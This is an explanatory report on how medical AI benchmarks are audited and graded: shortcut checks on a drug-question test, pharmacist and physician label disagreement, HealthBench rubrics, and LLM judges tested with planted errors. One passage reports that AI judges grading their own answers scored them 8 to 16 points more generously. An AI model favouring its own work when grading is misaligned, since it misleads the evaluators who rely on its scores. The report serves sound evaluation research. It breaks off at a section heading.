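|---|---|---|
| SNLI | −0.01 | 0.26 to 0.37 |
| FEVER | 0.13 | 0.63 to 0.68 |
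| HotpotQA, rebuilt with weak labels | about 0 | 0.002 at most |

In SNLI, a reader must judge whether one sentence follows from another, which serves as the evidence. For example, "There are at least three people on a loading dock" follows from a sentence about a woman there talking to two men. Swapping the evidence sentence changes the stronger readers' results, so the test does depend on the evidence. The swap makes no difference with the simple reader because it is a poor reader, but an auditor who saw only that result might conclude that the test doesn't depend on the evidence.

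SNLI still has a shortcut, which *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018) traced to the way crowd workers wrote the second sentences. Their writing habits revealed the label, so a basic text classifier could often predict it without seeing the first sentence. Shao found the same with one of the stronger models, which scored 60% from the second sentence alone, compared with about a third for guessing among the three labels.

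On FEVER, where the task is to decide whether a Wikipedia passage supports a claim, a reader's answers depended on the evidence. When it was given the wrong passages, it abstained on at least 1,980 of the 2,000 items. In the rebuilt HotpotQA, 578 of the 600 test items have the same label, so a reader could get nearly all of them right without using the evidence.

### Applying the audit to the medical test

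Kan's published figures are enough to calculate both numbers:

- $\text{MPDS} = 0.9310 / 0.8997 = 1.03$
- $\Delta\text{Evi} = 0.8997 - 0.8088 = 0.09$

An MPDS above 1 means the metadata predict the labels better than the system does. Shao also gives a version that first subtracts the accuracy of always choosing the most common label, which is 0.586 here. The corrected score is 1.10.

The 0.09 drop needs a comparison, because shuffled evidence will often point to the right action by chance. Suppose a system followed its evidence completely, and each passage always pointed to the action of the question it came from. The test labels are 58.6% "full", 35.1% "partial" and 6.3% "conflict", so after shuffling, the system would still be right on about $0.586^2 + 0.351^2 + 0.063^2 = 47\%$ of the questions. Kan's system fell only from 90% to 81%, about a fifth of the drop from 90% to 47%.

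The contrast with FEVER is more worrying for safety. If a system fetches a passage about the wrong drug, it should abstain. When Kan's system was given another question's evidence, it still chose the labelled action 81% of the time. None of those actions was to abstain, because the test has no label for abstaining. Some of the shuffled passages may have been relevant by chance, but most probably weren't.

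SNLI is a reason not to rely too heavily on the 0.09. That figure describes Kan's selector on this test, and a stronger reader might make more use of the evidence. Kan also reports one result for the shuffled run, without the spread over repeated shuffles that Shao recommends.

A random shuffle also mixes evidence that should change the answer with evidence that shouldn't. Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, separated the two. They asked eight systems yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays, then swapped in another patient's X-ray, once with the same label and once with the opposite one. One medical model answered "yes" whatever it was shown. Four systems responded to the image, but they changed only 48% to 60% of their correct answers when the label was reversed. They also changed 18% to 26% when the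 new X-ray had the same label and the answer should have stayed the same.

The X-ray labels come from reports and are often wrong, so some of the "opposite" images probably weren't opposite. This is still a better test than random shuffling. A similar test for drug questions would replace a passage that permits a drug in pregnancy with one that forbids it, and check whether the answer changes.

It would also help to set a minimum size for the change. In *Automated grounding verification of AI statements about chest radiographs* (2026), a program that checks claims passes the evidence tests if its ability to tell good claims from bad ones falls by any amount both when the evidence is replaced and when it is removed. Kan's system would pass an equivalent test of action accuracy, even though it gave so many of the same answers with the wrong evidence.

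### Familiar sources

Kan's training set and the test set have no questions in common, but they share much of the source material. Of the 319 test questions, 241 (76%) share a source address with a training question, and 169 (53%) share the exact text of their evidence. Tuning a system on the training questions may therefore fit it to particular documents.

Kan therefore scored the system separately on the 78 test questions whose source and evidence were both new. Accuracy was 76.9%, down from 90.0%. The breakdown by source suggests that the drop had a cause other than unfamiliar documents.

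| Source | Correct, whole test | Correct, new sources only |
|---|---|---|
| openFDA (mainly drug labels) | 195 of 209 | no questions |
| FAERS (the FDA's side-effect reports) | 41 of 41 | 9 of 9 |
| PubMed papers | 35 of 38 | 35 of 38 |
| PubMedQA | 16 of 31 | 16 of 31 |
| **Total** | **287 of 319 (90.0%)** | **60 of 78 (76.9%)** |

The questions from PubMed papers and PubMedQA are the same in both columns because they were all new already. The score falls because the openFDA questions drop out, which raises PubMedQA's share of the total from 10% to 40%. PubMedQA is hard for this system because its "yes", "no" and "maybe" answers don't correspond neatly to "full", "conflict" and "partial". For example, a study that finds no benefit from a drug is a clear "no" but may not conflict with anything.

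So the 76.9% is a poor estimate of how well the system would do on new documents of the kind it mostly handles. Drug labels make up most of the test, but it gives no estimate for new ones because every openFDA question shares a source with the training set. The lookup rule got 65 of the 78 right (83.3%), again without reading anything.

### What the pharmacist audit found

All of these figures measure agreement with the weak labels. The only check on the labels themselves is the 100-item pharmacist audit. Kan publishes the totals and a list of the disagreements, and the full table follows from them:

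| Weak label | Audit: full | Audit: conditional | Audit: conflict | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | **36** | 11 | 0 | 47 |
| Conditional | 11 | **35** | 0 | 46 |
| Conflict | 2 | 3 | **2** | 7 |
| **Total** | **49** | **49** | **2** | **100** |

The diagonal holds the 73 agreements behind the kappa of 0.50. None of the 93 "full" and "conditional" labels turned into a conflict.

For a patient, though, the difference between full and conditional support can be critical, as with "You can take ibuprofen" and "you can take ibuprofen before 20 weeks." Of the 47 "full" labels in the sample, 11 (23%) needed a condition, though with a sample this small the true share could be anywhere from about 14% to 37%. The test set has 187 "full" labels. If 23% of them also need a condition, the system gets credit for leaving it out on about 44 questions.

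The test has only 20 "conflict" labels. If they are as unreliable as the audited labels, the test has very few real examples of conflicting evidence, one of the situations the system was designed for.

The audit also limits how often the system can agree with the pharmacists. Suppose that 73% of the test labels are right, as in the audit. The system matches the label on 90% of the questions and departs from it on 10%. If all of its departures are on questions with wrong labels, it agrees with the pharmacists on at most $73 + 10 = 83\%$ of the questions. If they are all on questions with correct labels, it agrees on $73 - 10 = 63\%$. The same calculation for the lookup rule gives 66% to 80%. That range lies inside the system's range, so nobody can tell from these figures which of the two a pharmacist would agree with more often.

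This assumes that the auditors were right, and Kan says little about them. Kan describes three passes. In the last, the auditors used official web sources to review every case that still disagreed with the weak label, and they changed nothing. But the paper doesn't say how many pharmacists took part, what experience they had, whether they worked independently, or how often they disagreed with each other. It also doesn't explain how Kan chose the 100 items, or whether the auditors could see the weak labels from the start. By the third pass they presumably knew which items were in dispute, because those were the only ones left to review. The audit may well have been careful, but readers can't check whether it counts as expert adjudication.

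### Comparing designs

The paper compares designs on the same questions, evidence and labels. Kan's system picked the labelled action more often than the version with the same thresholds for every intent, by 35 percentage points (interval 29 to 41). Much of this gap presumably comes from the intent rules, which suit labels made partly from the same information the rules use.

In a cleaner comparison, Kan kept the rules and replaced only the part that scores the evidence. The version with Kan's scoring method got 287 questions right, and the version with the replacement got 276. On the 78 questions with new sources, the scores were 60 and 45. Both versions can use the same shortcuts, so shortcuts are less likely to explain the difference. This is decent evidence that Kan's scoring method works better than the replacement with these rules and labels.

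Weak labels can be good enough for comparing systems even when experts dispute many of the labels. *EarlyDx* (2026), a test of diagnosis in emergency departments, uses a language model to judge whether a patient's record fully or only partly supports each diagnosis. Four experts re-rated 1,000 of the cases, and their agreement with each other was only moderate, with kappas from 0.51 to 0.64. Rescoring the systems on only the diagnoses that at least three of the four experts had confirmed left the ranking unchanged and increased the winner's lead from 0.188 to 0.267 on a scale from 0 to 1. The rescoring could only remove diagnoses, so it doesn't show what would happen if the language model had also missed some.

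Model rankings can change when questions that don't require the image are removed. Asadi and colleagues removed every question that at least one of three models could answer without the image, which was about three-quarters of each benchmark. On two of the three benchmarks, the best model stayed first and the other two swapped places. On the medical benchmark, those two models had started less than half a point apart, so the main lesson is probably to ignore small gaps between scores.

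Kan could run the *EarlyDx* check by scoring each design against the pharmacists' labels on the 100 audited items. The paper uses the audit only to describe the limits of the weak labels. A hundred items would be too few to rank designs with similar scores, but they might show whether the 35-point gap remains.

### What Kan says deployment would need

Kan says validation for deployment would require three things. The first is independently sampled data from sources that don't overlap with the training data. For this system, the sample has to include new drug labels, which the 78-question subset lacks. Someone other than the system's developer could select the labels, along with real questions people have asked about those drugs.

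The second is expert adjudication. The 100-item audit is a start, but clinicians would have to assign the final labels for the whole test. Rare categories would need extra items, because two confirmed conflicts are too few to show how a system handles conflicting evidence.

The third is naturally occurring cases for abstention, which the main test lacks. Kan tested abstention, the fourth action, by taking the same 319 questions, deleting all the evidence, and changing every correct action to "abstain". The system abstained on all 319, and so did the simpler version with the same thresholds for every intent. This confirms that the system abstains when it has no evidence, which a simple check for missing evidence could also ensure. Abstaining is harder when the system has retrieved a page that looks relevant but lacks the answer, such as a page about ibuprofen that contains nothing about pregnancy.

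Existing tests may already contain some of these cases. Ye and colleagues found MedCalc-Bench questions that couldn't be answered from the patient's notes. They suggested keeping these questions, changing the recorded answer to "N/A", and stating in the instructions that abstaining is sometimes correct. The questions lack information in ordinary ways, such as a laboratory value missing from the notes, and the rest of the record could still lead a model to answer.

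## How do experts set the right answer, and how often do they disagree?

Kan's paper gives little detail on how the pharmacists carried out their audit. If test builders want others to trust an expert reference standard, they have to decide before labelling starts who the raters will be, how they will work and how they will settle disputes, and then publish those decisions.

*TAF-MED* (Jamil and Schmitt, 2026) did most of this on a small scale. In each of its 500 invented conversations, a user with a serious condition, such as a dental abscess with a swollen face, plans to treat it without a doctor and asks for medication advice in three different ways. Eight chatbots replied, and two physicians sorted 1,200 of the replies into three classes. An "unsafe" reply helps the user carry out the plan, for instance by naming a drug or a dose. A "leaky" reply reveals relevant information about medication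 without helping the user carry out the plan, and a "safe" reply does neither.

### The procedure, step by step

1. Choose raters who know the subject. For *MedExpert*, a set of 540 questions and answers on young adult mental health and prenatal care, Yarmohammadi, DeLucia and colleagues (2026) used experts in those fields. Jamil and Schmitt's raters were an orthopaedic surgeon and a gynaecologist. That suits the conversations about infections after surgery and warning signs in pregnancy, but others are about infant fever and diabetic emergencies.
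2. Write the rules down. The *TAF-MED* guide asks first whether the reply contains medication information tied to the case, and then whether it recommends, confirms, doses, substitutes or helps the user obtain a treatment. If it does, the reply is unsafe, even if it also tells the user to see a doctor. Without that rule, two doctors could easily judge such a reply differently.
3. Hide which model wrote each answer. Jamil and Schmitt also hid the labels that an automated judge had given, and showed each physician the conversations in a different random order.
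4. Have the raters work separately. Neither physician saw the other's labels until both had finished.
5. Measure agreement before any discussion, because afterwards it is perfect by design. The two physicians gave the same label to 1,106 of the 1,200 replies (92.2%, kappa 0.858).
6. Settle the disputes by a stated rule. The physicians went through the other 94 replies together and applied the written guide. With only two raters, one may simply give way to the other, so a third who has not heard the argument is a useful addition.
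7. Keep the finished set away from developers. Jamil and Schmitt fixed the conversations before they collected any replies, but they plan to publish the set, and developers could then train on it.

*OpenMTB-Audit* reviewed its 50 expert-labelled cancer cases while its system was still being refined. It therefore reports the system's kappa of 0.833 on those cases only as agreement after refinement, not as independent validation. Keeping cases private doesn't guarantee an independent test either. *InclusionMed* (2026), which ranks models on several medical tests, keeps 312 diagnostic cases private, but they come from published reports in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which a model may have read in training.

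Jamil and Schmitt's 92% agreement is high, but their physicians had two advantages. The guide's questions are about things a reader can point to in the text, and the same two physicians had already reviewed and corrected all 500 scenarios, so they knew the test unusually well. In 69 of their 94 disagreements, one physician chose the middle label, "leaky", although only 48 replies ended up with that label. In the other 25, about 2% of all replies, one physician chose "safe" and the other chose "unsafe".

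### Examination keys

An exam's answer key is also an expert reference standard, but evaluators usually use it as is. One physician's review for *Medmarks* showed that MedQA contains faulty questions, but at least one more reviewer would be needed to find out how many of the rejected questions another doctor would have kept.

These faults matter more as scores rise. If 3% of an answer key is wrong, that barely affects a comparison between models that score 50% and 60%. But 3% is more than the gap between models that score 97% and 99%, so the faulty questions could decide which ranks first.

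### How OpenAI built HealthBench

OpenAI used expert labelling on a much larger scale in HealthBench, which it released in May 2025. According to HTN's *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems* (2025), OpenAI worked with 262 physicians who practise across 60 countries. The test has 5,000 realistic conversations, each with its own physician-written rubric. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports 48,000 criteria in total, or nearly ten per conversation. The criteria cover accuracy, completeness, communication, use of context and adherence to instructions.

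Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points, and an answer's score is the points it earns divided by the most it could have earned. Suppose the rubric for the ibuprofen question gives 10 points for stating the 20-week limit and 5 for asking how far along the woman is, and takes away 8 for calling ibuprofen safe throughout pregnancy. An answer that states the limit but omits the question earns 10 of 15 points, or 67%. The omission may or may not be dangerous. An automated grader, GPT-4.1, marks which criteria each answer meets.

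HealthBench also has two subsets, one of difficult conversations and one that uses only criteria validated by at least two physicians. OpenAI published these scores when it launched GPT-5:

| Model | All of HealthBench | Difficult conversations | Criteria validated by 2+ physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 32.0% | 0.0% | 88.7% |
| o3 | 59.8% | 31.6% | 92.8% |
| GPT-5 (thinking) | 67.2% | 46.2% | 95.7% |

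The models in the table are long out of date, but it shows how much a score depends on which items the builder picks. GPT-5 scores 46% on one part of a benchmark and 96% on another part of the same benchmark. In November 2026, *InclusionMed* left HealthBench out of its index because HealthBench no longer distinguished well enough between the eight models in a trial run.

### HealthBench Professional and its hard cases

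OpenAI released a successor, HealthBench Professional, in April 2026. It has 525 conversations between clinicians and ChatGPT about patient care, documentation and medical research. At least three physicians wrote and revised the rubrics over three phases. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* gives the scores at launch:

| Who answered | Score out of 100 |
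|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 in ChatGPT for Clinicians | 59.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 48.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 47.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43.8 |
| Physicians with unlimited time and web access | 43.7 |
| Grok 4.2 | 36.1 |

In *InclusionMed*'s November 2026 breakdown, the top ten models on its index had a median score of 61.9 on questions about the reproductive system and 42.2 on problems that affected several body systems. All ten did better at communicating with patients than at making clinical decisions. Their median was 79.3 on criteria about giving advice people can act on and 66.1 on criteria about gathering information, such as asking how far along a pregnancy is.

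None of these numbers estimates how often a system fails in use, because OpenAI chose the 525 conversations from a pool of 15,079 in a way that made conversations difficult for its recent models about 3.5 times as common as they were in the pool. Suppose 10% of the pool is difficult, and a model fails on 60% of the difficult conversations and 5% of the rest. It would fail on 10.5% of the pool but 24% of the test, where 35% of the conversations are difficult.

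Someone who knew each conversation's chance of selection could correct for this. But in about a third of the examples, doctors were trying to make the model fail, and nobody knows how often clinicians have conversations like that at work.

In the launch figures, ChatGPT for Clinicians scored 59.0 on the benchmark, while doctors who tried it on 6,924 conversations in their everyday work rated 99.6% of its responses safe and accurate. The doctors' rating is closer to a failure rate, but it depends on what they noticed and were willing to call unsafe.

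The selection of conversations can't explain why OpenAI's model beat the physicians, since it picked out ones that were hard for OpenAI's models. The rubrics might explain part of the model's lead, if they reward thoroughness that busy doctors don't aim for.

### Where the disagreement comes from

OpenAI also had physicians grade answers themselves, using 34 criteria that other physicians had agreed were relevant. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 of these grading decisions by 186 physicians. The decisions covered 29,511 cases, each pairing one answer with one criterion, and 94% of the cases had exactly two graders. The graders disagreed on 22.5% of the cases.

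Physicians marked the criterion as met 77% of the time, so two who graded at random at that rate would agree on about 65% of cases ($0.77^2 + 0.23^2$). Assuming two graders per case, the observed agreement of 77.5% gives a kappa of roughly $(0.775 - 0.646)/(1 - 0.646) = 0.36$, well below the 0.858 in *TAF-MED*.

Physicians disagree about facts as well as style. In 5,105 of the cases, two physicians judged whether the answer was free of factually incorrect information. In *Position*, Kaul and Khurshid (2026) report that both physicians found an error in 451 answers and only one did in 1,258, so when one physician reported an error, the other usually had not.

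An obvious explanation is that some physicians are stricter than others. Borgohain and Mariathas tested it with a model that splits each decision into parts:

$$y = \mu + a_{\text{physician}} + b_{\text{criterion}} + \varepsilon$$

Here $y$ is 1 if the physician marked the criterion as met and 0 otherwise, $\mu$ is the average, $a$ is the physician's general leniency, $b$ is how easy the criterion is to meet, and $\varepsilon$ is whatever remains.

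| Source | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Physician | 0.0043 | 2.4% |
| Criterion | 0.0286 | 15.8% |
| Everything else | 0.1477 | 81.8% |

Differences in strictness between physicians matter little. The variance of 0.0043 gives a standard deviation of about 0.066, so a typical physician's pass rate is within six or seven percentage points of the average. Removing the votes of the seven most unusual graders lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 points, so a test builder would gain almost nothing by replacing the harsh graders.

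The 81.8% is a share of the variation in all the decisions, not of the disagreement alone. Some of that variation arises because some answers really do meet a criterion and others don't. The 22.5% disagreement rate can be used to separate the two roughly. When two graders split on a case, the variance within that case is 0.5, and when they agree it is zero, so the average is $0.225 \times 0.5 \approx 0.11$. About three-quarters of the unexplained 0.148 is therefore disagreement between physicians who looked at the same answer, and the rest is mostly real differences between answers.

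Borgohain and Mariathas then tried to predict which cases experts would disagree on, and mostly failed. The criterion explained 4% to 7% of the variation in disagreement, depending on the method. No medical specialty differed reliably from any other. Predictions from numerical representations of each case's full text were no better than chance.

Missing information was one of the few things that helped. In a separate exercise, physicians had sorted some of the conversations by the kind of uncertainty they involved:

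| Kind of uncertainty | Cases with disagreement |
|---|---|
| None | 13.2% |
| Medicine has no clear answer | 13.4% |
| Missing context or ambiguous wording | 28.0% |

Physicians disagreed much more often when the question left out information. For example, if a woman asks about ibuprofen without saying how many weeks pregnant she is, one doctor may accept a general warning while another insists that the system should have asked. Physicians disagreed no more often when medical knowledge was uncertain than when it was settled, presumably because they can agree that an answer should admit the uncertainty.

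A test builder could reduce this disagreement by adding the missing details to the questions, but they would then look less like what people really type. It may be better to keep the questions unchanged and make the criteria more specific, for example "asks how far along the pregnancy is". Neither change would remove most of the disagreement, since the type of uncertainty accounts for only about 3% of the variation.

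No doctor graded the same case twice, so some of the remaining variation may come from individual doctors being inconsistent. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study of breast biopsies in which pathologists who re-examined samples with borderline abnormalities gave the same diagnosis only 53% of the time.

### Agreement on errors and agreement on omissions

How often experts agree also depends on what they judge. For *CQA-EVAL*, Bologna, Pan and colleagues (2025) hired six physicians through a freelance platform and tested them in two pilot rounds. The study used 100 questions that patients had sent to a health app, each with one answer from a doctor and two from language models. Three physicians rated each answer for correctness, relevance and whether it communicated the risks. They rated some answers as a whole and others sentence by sentence, with up to six sentences per answer.

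| | Agreement, whole answer | Agreement, by sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.74 | 0.88 to 0.90 |
| Relevance | 0.71 | 0.29 to 0.32 |
| Communicates risks | 0.24 | 0.27 to 0.43 |

The ranges come from two ways of processing the sentence ratings. The figures are values of Randolph's kappa, which assumes that raters guessing at random would use every category equally often. It can be much higher than Cohen's kappa for the same ratings. For the two raters in the first section who agreed on 90 of 100 drugs, Cohen's kappa is slightly below zero and Randolph's is 0.80. The numbers in this table are therefore not comparable with the 0.858 from *TAF-MED*.

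It makes sense that the experts in the table agree more about whether a statement is correct than about whether a warning is missing. A doctor can check a sentence such as "ibuprofen is an NSAID" without reading anything else. To find a missing warning, the rater has to decide which warnings the answer needed, and doctors differ on that. This disagreement is a problem for safety work because most of the severe errors that Wu and colleagues found were omissions.

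Rating by sentence took almost twice as long, at 460 seconds per answer compared with 239. Bologna and colleagues found that rating three sentences produced nearly the same results as rating six, which would save about half that time. A list of required warnings, written in advance, would probably help raters catch omissions more than extra reading time would.

### Two oncologists, two policies

In *OpenMTB-Audit*, two oncologists judged whether the evidence supported a proposed lung cancer drug for an invented patient in each of 50 cases. They worked independently, without seeing the benchmark's labels or the AI systems' answers, and labelled each case "supported", "partially supported", "unsupported" or "insufficient information". One matched the benchmark on all 50 cases and the other on 34, so they also agreed with each other on 34 (kappa 0.553). The sample was harder than the full set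 because AI systems had disagreed on 30 of the 50 cases.

The second oncologist agreed with 19 of the 20 "unsupported" labels but only 1 of the 10 "insufficient information" labels. In seven of the 16 disputed cases, the first oncologist would not endorse a drug without knowing how well the patient coped with daily life and what treatment they had already had, while the second accepted the genetic evidence in the record. In three others, the drug was approved for the patient's type of tumour but perhaps wasn't the best choice.

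The two doctors disagreed about how much a doctor needs to know before endorsing a drug, and neither had made an obvious mistake. The same question arises in deciding when an AI system should abstain. The researchers left the disagreements unresolved and reported them as a finding.

### When the experts agree and are wrong

Even unanimous experts can be mistaken about what helps patients. For example, screening for breast, prostate and lung cancer proved less worthwhile in randomised trials than doctors had expected. Kaul and Khurshid argue that medical AI relies too heavily on opinions, guidelines and drug labels, and too little on what happened to patients after treatment. They reviewed 789 published evaluations of language models that involved treatment, and found that 702 (89%) judged answers against guidelines or human opinion.

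One of Kaul and Khurshid's examples is an 87-year-old woman with heart failure and swollen feet. The swelling was a side effect of the drug diltiazem, and the furosemide she took for it was lowering her potassium. Her physician stopped the diltiazem, reduced the furosemide and treated her successfully. When Kaul and Khurshid gave the case to OpenEvidence, its plan followed the guidelines and increased the furosemide. Guidelines don't usually cover chains of side effects like this one.

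The example shows that an answer can follow a guideline and still miss the cause of the problem. Such an answer might get full marks under a rubric built from the same guideline. One patient's case can't prove that the other plan would have failed, because nobody tried it on her.

Expert panels may not correct for this. Kaul and Khurshid traced about 86% of the clinical criteria in HealthBench Professional to a passage in a guideline or similar document, whereas studies of real practice find that doctors follow guidelines only 55% to 60% of the time. Kaul and Khurshid suspect that doctors who grade answers in the abstract rely on the documents and leave out what they know from experience. They may be right, but the two percentages measure different things, and some of the gap in practice exists because doctors forgot or never learned the recommended care.

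Kaul and Khurshid want more tests in which a model predicts the results of completed randomised trials. This is a good idea for questions about which treatment works better, where trial results should override a panel's opinion if the two conflict. It is much less useful for many safety questions. Researchers won't randomly assign women at 25 weeks of pregnancy to take ibuprofen to test its safety, so the FDA's warning had to rely on other kinds of evidence.

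The best reply to the objection is that trials test treatments, so someone still has to judge whether an answer applies a trial's result to the right patient, mentions the known risks and asks for the missing facts. Many dangerous answers also contradict established medical knowledge, and a competent doctor can spot those without new outcome data. Kaul and Khurshid accept part of this. They think people should keep judging qualities such as empathy and ethics, and they propose a gradual shift towards outcome data. In the meantime, evaluators should describe a high score against an expert key as agreement with current medical opinion.

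### When to report disagreement instead of resolving it

Discussion works well when one rater has missed a fact or misapplied a rule, as may have happened in some of the 94 disputes in *TAF-MED*. The raters can correct the label, and the evaluator can publish how often they agreed before the discussion alongside the final answers. If the raters disagree because the question or the criterion is vague, the test builder should fix the item before anyone uses it to score a system.

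If qualified raters have the same facts, understand the rule and still disagree, a single label leaves out that disagreement, which the buyer needs to know about. A system that copied the first oncologist in *OpenMTB-Audit* would score 100% against that doctor and 68% against the second. A hospital that saw both figures could ask its own oncologists which policy they follow. Borgohain and Mariathas suggest reporting results separately for cases where experts agree and cases where they disagree, so that readers can tell a system that makes clear mistakes from one whose answers match a minority of doctors.

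Most HealthBench cases have only two graders, so when they disagree there is no majority. A third grader would break the tie, but a two-to-one vote can hide a warning from the only doctor who noticed a danger. If a rater reports potential for severe harm, the evaluator should keep that report visible even if the other raters disagree.

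## Can automated judges replace clinicians as graders?

Physicians wrote HealthBench's rubrics, but a language model does the grading. The software takes one answer at a time and works through its rubric:

1. It sends the judge the conversation, the answer and a single criterion.
2. The judge decides whether the answer meets that criterion.
3. The software asks about the next criterion in a separate request, until it reaches the end of the rubric.
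4. It turns the verdicts into a score.

Physicians write the rubric, but no clinician reads the answer being graded. Each of the judge's verdicts is therefore a weak label, and the score is a sum of weak labels. The score can be wrong because the judge misapplies a criterion or because the answer contains an error that no criterion mentions. Comparing the judge with physicians who use the same rubric can reveal only the misapplied criteria.

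### Agreement with physicians

OpenAI made this comparison for GPT-4.1, HealthBench's judge, using a measure called macro-F1. For the verdict "met", precision is the share of the judge's "met" verdicts that the physician shares, and recall is the share of the physician's "met" verdicts that the judge reproduces. F1 combines them:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

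Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 for "met" and the F1 for "not met", so the rarer verdict counts as much as the common one. HealthBench's physicians marked criteria as met 77% of the time. A judge that always returned "met" would match their verdicts in 77% of cases, but its macro-F1 would be only about 0.44 because its F1 for "not met" would be zero.

*Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) repeated OpenAI's check on 3,000 examples and found that GPT-4.1 had a macro-F1 of 0.707 against physicians, compared with 0.681 for physicians against each other. Physicians often disagree, so their agreement with each other is a low standard to match. The physicians' grades also cover only HealthBench's 34 shared criteria, which account for about 14% of all the criteria in its rubrics, while the rest are each specific to one question.

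Other studies also found that automated judges agree with clinicians about as well as clinicians agree with each other. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*, Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues (2026) had ten physicians and nine models mark short answers as correct or incorrect. *PatientAgentBench* (2026) compared a jury of models with clinicians on six qualities of a health assistant.

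| Study | Judge and clinicians | Clinicians with each other | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench check, repeated by Agnoli and colleagues | 0.707 | 0.681 | Macro-F1 |
| Philipp and colleagues, best judge | 0.694 | 0.709 | Kappa with the panel's majority |
| *PatientAgentBench* | 79% to 93% | 63% to 93% | Scores within one level |

The jury's lowest figure, 79%, was for clinical safety, and its highest was for conversational quality.

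An automated judge and a physician can make different mistakes, so similar agreement doesn't make them interchangeable. In Philipp and colleagues' study, five models graded their own answers, and four were 8 to 16 percentage points more generous to them than models from other families were. The same bias could affect HealthBench Professional, whose standard judge is GPT-5.4. If OpenAI used that judge for the launch scores, GPT-5.4 graded its own answers when it beat Claude Opus 4.7 by about one point. Grading one criterion at a time probably leaves less room for favouritism than a single overall verdict, but a one-point lead is still too small to rely on.

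Automated judges also rarely abstain when a question is too hard for them. The typical physician in the German study declined to judge 2.7% of answers to the easiest questions and 13.7% of answers to the hardest. Gemini 3 Flash, the judge whose grades were closest to the physicians', graded all 19,000 answers. Adding more judges barely improved accuracy. The best panel of five had a kappa of 0.695, compared with 0.694 for Gemini 3 Flash alone.

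### Errors that no criterion mentions

*When Rubrics Fail* (Farrow, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested what rubrics miss by planting errors in answers and checking whether the scores fell. OpenAI's o3 model wrote the original answers. Another model added one error from a list of 13 types, such as a wrong dose or an invented study, and changed as little else as possible. A program checked the size of each edit, and a third model checked that the error was present and could plausibly affect care.

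Twelve clinical reviewers, including five doctors, examined 117 of the HealthBench pairs, with two reviewers per pair. In 80% of reviews, they said the error would change the diagnosis or treatment. The judge then graded both versions of each answer with the benchmark's rubric. LiveMedBench, in the table below, is another medical benchmark with rubrics.

| Benchmark | Original scored higher | Same score | Version with the error scored higher |
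|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 31.1% | 57.7% | 11.2% |
| LiveMedBench | 16.1% | 76.6% | 7.3% |
| HealthBench Professional | 7.0% | 89.2% | 3.7% |

HealthBench Professional did worst, probably because its rubrics average about two criteria per question, compared with eleven in HealthBench. When the planted error was a wrong dose, the wrong version scored higher than the original on its rubrics in 3.6% of pairs and lower in another 3.6%.

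HealthBench's results depend heavily on the type of error. Three models also labelled whether any question-specific criterion covered the content the error changed, and although these labels are weak too, the pattern is clear.

| Planted error | Original scored higher | No specific criterion covered it |
|---|---|---|
| Telling a patient to wait when they need care | 73% | 24% |
| Wrong treatment | 61% | 45% |
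| Missed contraindication | 57% | 47% |
| Omission | 34% | 35% |
| Wrong dose | 20% | 72% |
| Invented evidence | 19% | 95% |
| Wrong threshold, such as a blood pressure target | 16% | 88% |

A physician writing a rubric can foresee that an answer about chest pain should mention emergency care, but can't foresee every wrong number a model might write. Most omissions did have a relevant criterion, yet the score seldom fell. Perhaps the remaining text still met the criterion, or the judge failed to detect that it no longer did. Either way, this is a serious weakness in a safety test, because many severe errors are omissions.

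Harm rates based on rubrics also miss any harmful claim that the physicians who wrote the rubrics didn't think of. For example, Agnoli and colleagues used GPT-4.1 and HealthBench's rubrics to grade the AI Overviews that Google shows above its search results. Where a rubric named a specific inaccurate or harmful claim, 22.2% of the overviews contained such content.

Criteria that name the relevant fact help a rubric separate correct answers from wrong ones, but simply adding more criteria is not enough. HealthBench questions with more criteria had fewer ties, but the original outscored the wrong version in only 68% of decided pairs on questions with the most criteria, compared with 88% on those with the fewest. In a separate experiment with 490 pairs of correct and false answers, Farrow and colleagues removed the fact-checking criteria from detailed rubrics, and ties on the hardest pairs rose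 from 3.6% to 39%.

Planted errors are not a sample of real ones. Each was a single small change to a mostly good answer, and a model that gets a dose wrong in practice may make other mistakes that the rubric does catch. Some of the planted errors were also harmless, so the tie rate overstates the rubrics' failures. But the reviewers agreed strongly that wrong doses and thresholds could change care, and the rubrics were especially bad at detecting those. Errors may also be harder to detect in better answers. When the same model planted errors in both sets of answers, the rubrics scored the original higher in 47% of pairs for OpenBioLLM, a weak medical model, and 31% for o3. Part of the difference is because o3's answers were longer.

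### Three graders, one rubric

Farrow and colleagues also had three strong models, GPT-4.1, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM 5.2, grade the same 2,039 HealthBench pairs. For each pair, a grader could score the original higher, lower or the same. All three graders agreed on only 37.7% of pairs. Exactly two agreed on 53.6%, and all three differed on 8.8%. Kappa between any two graders ranged from 0.20 to 0.32.

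The graders agreed on individual criteria 85% to 90% of the time. The outcome for a pair is much less stable because one changed verdict can break a tie. If each criterion has a 5% chance of a random change between the two versions, at least one of 11 criteria will change in $1 - 0.95^{11} = 43\%$ of pairs. Most of the graders' disagreements were between a tie and a preference rather than complete reversals.

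A stronger judge can help with some errors. Gemini 3.1 Pro was much better than GPT-4.1 at penalising unsupported extra diagnoses and missed contraindications. But all three graders were close to chance on wrong thresholds, where the rubric usually contained nothing for them to check.

One possible repair was to add a criterion for each known type of error. This caught 91% of invented evidence, but it also flagged real studies as invented, especially ones published after the judge's training data ended. Another repair split answers into claims and searched the web for support. Among 380 pairs that the rubric had scored as ties, it flagged about 78% of the planted errors. It also flagged claims in 55% of the original answers, but nobody checked how many of those claims were wrong.

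### Asking the judge about harm directly

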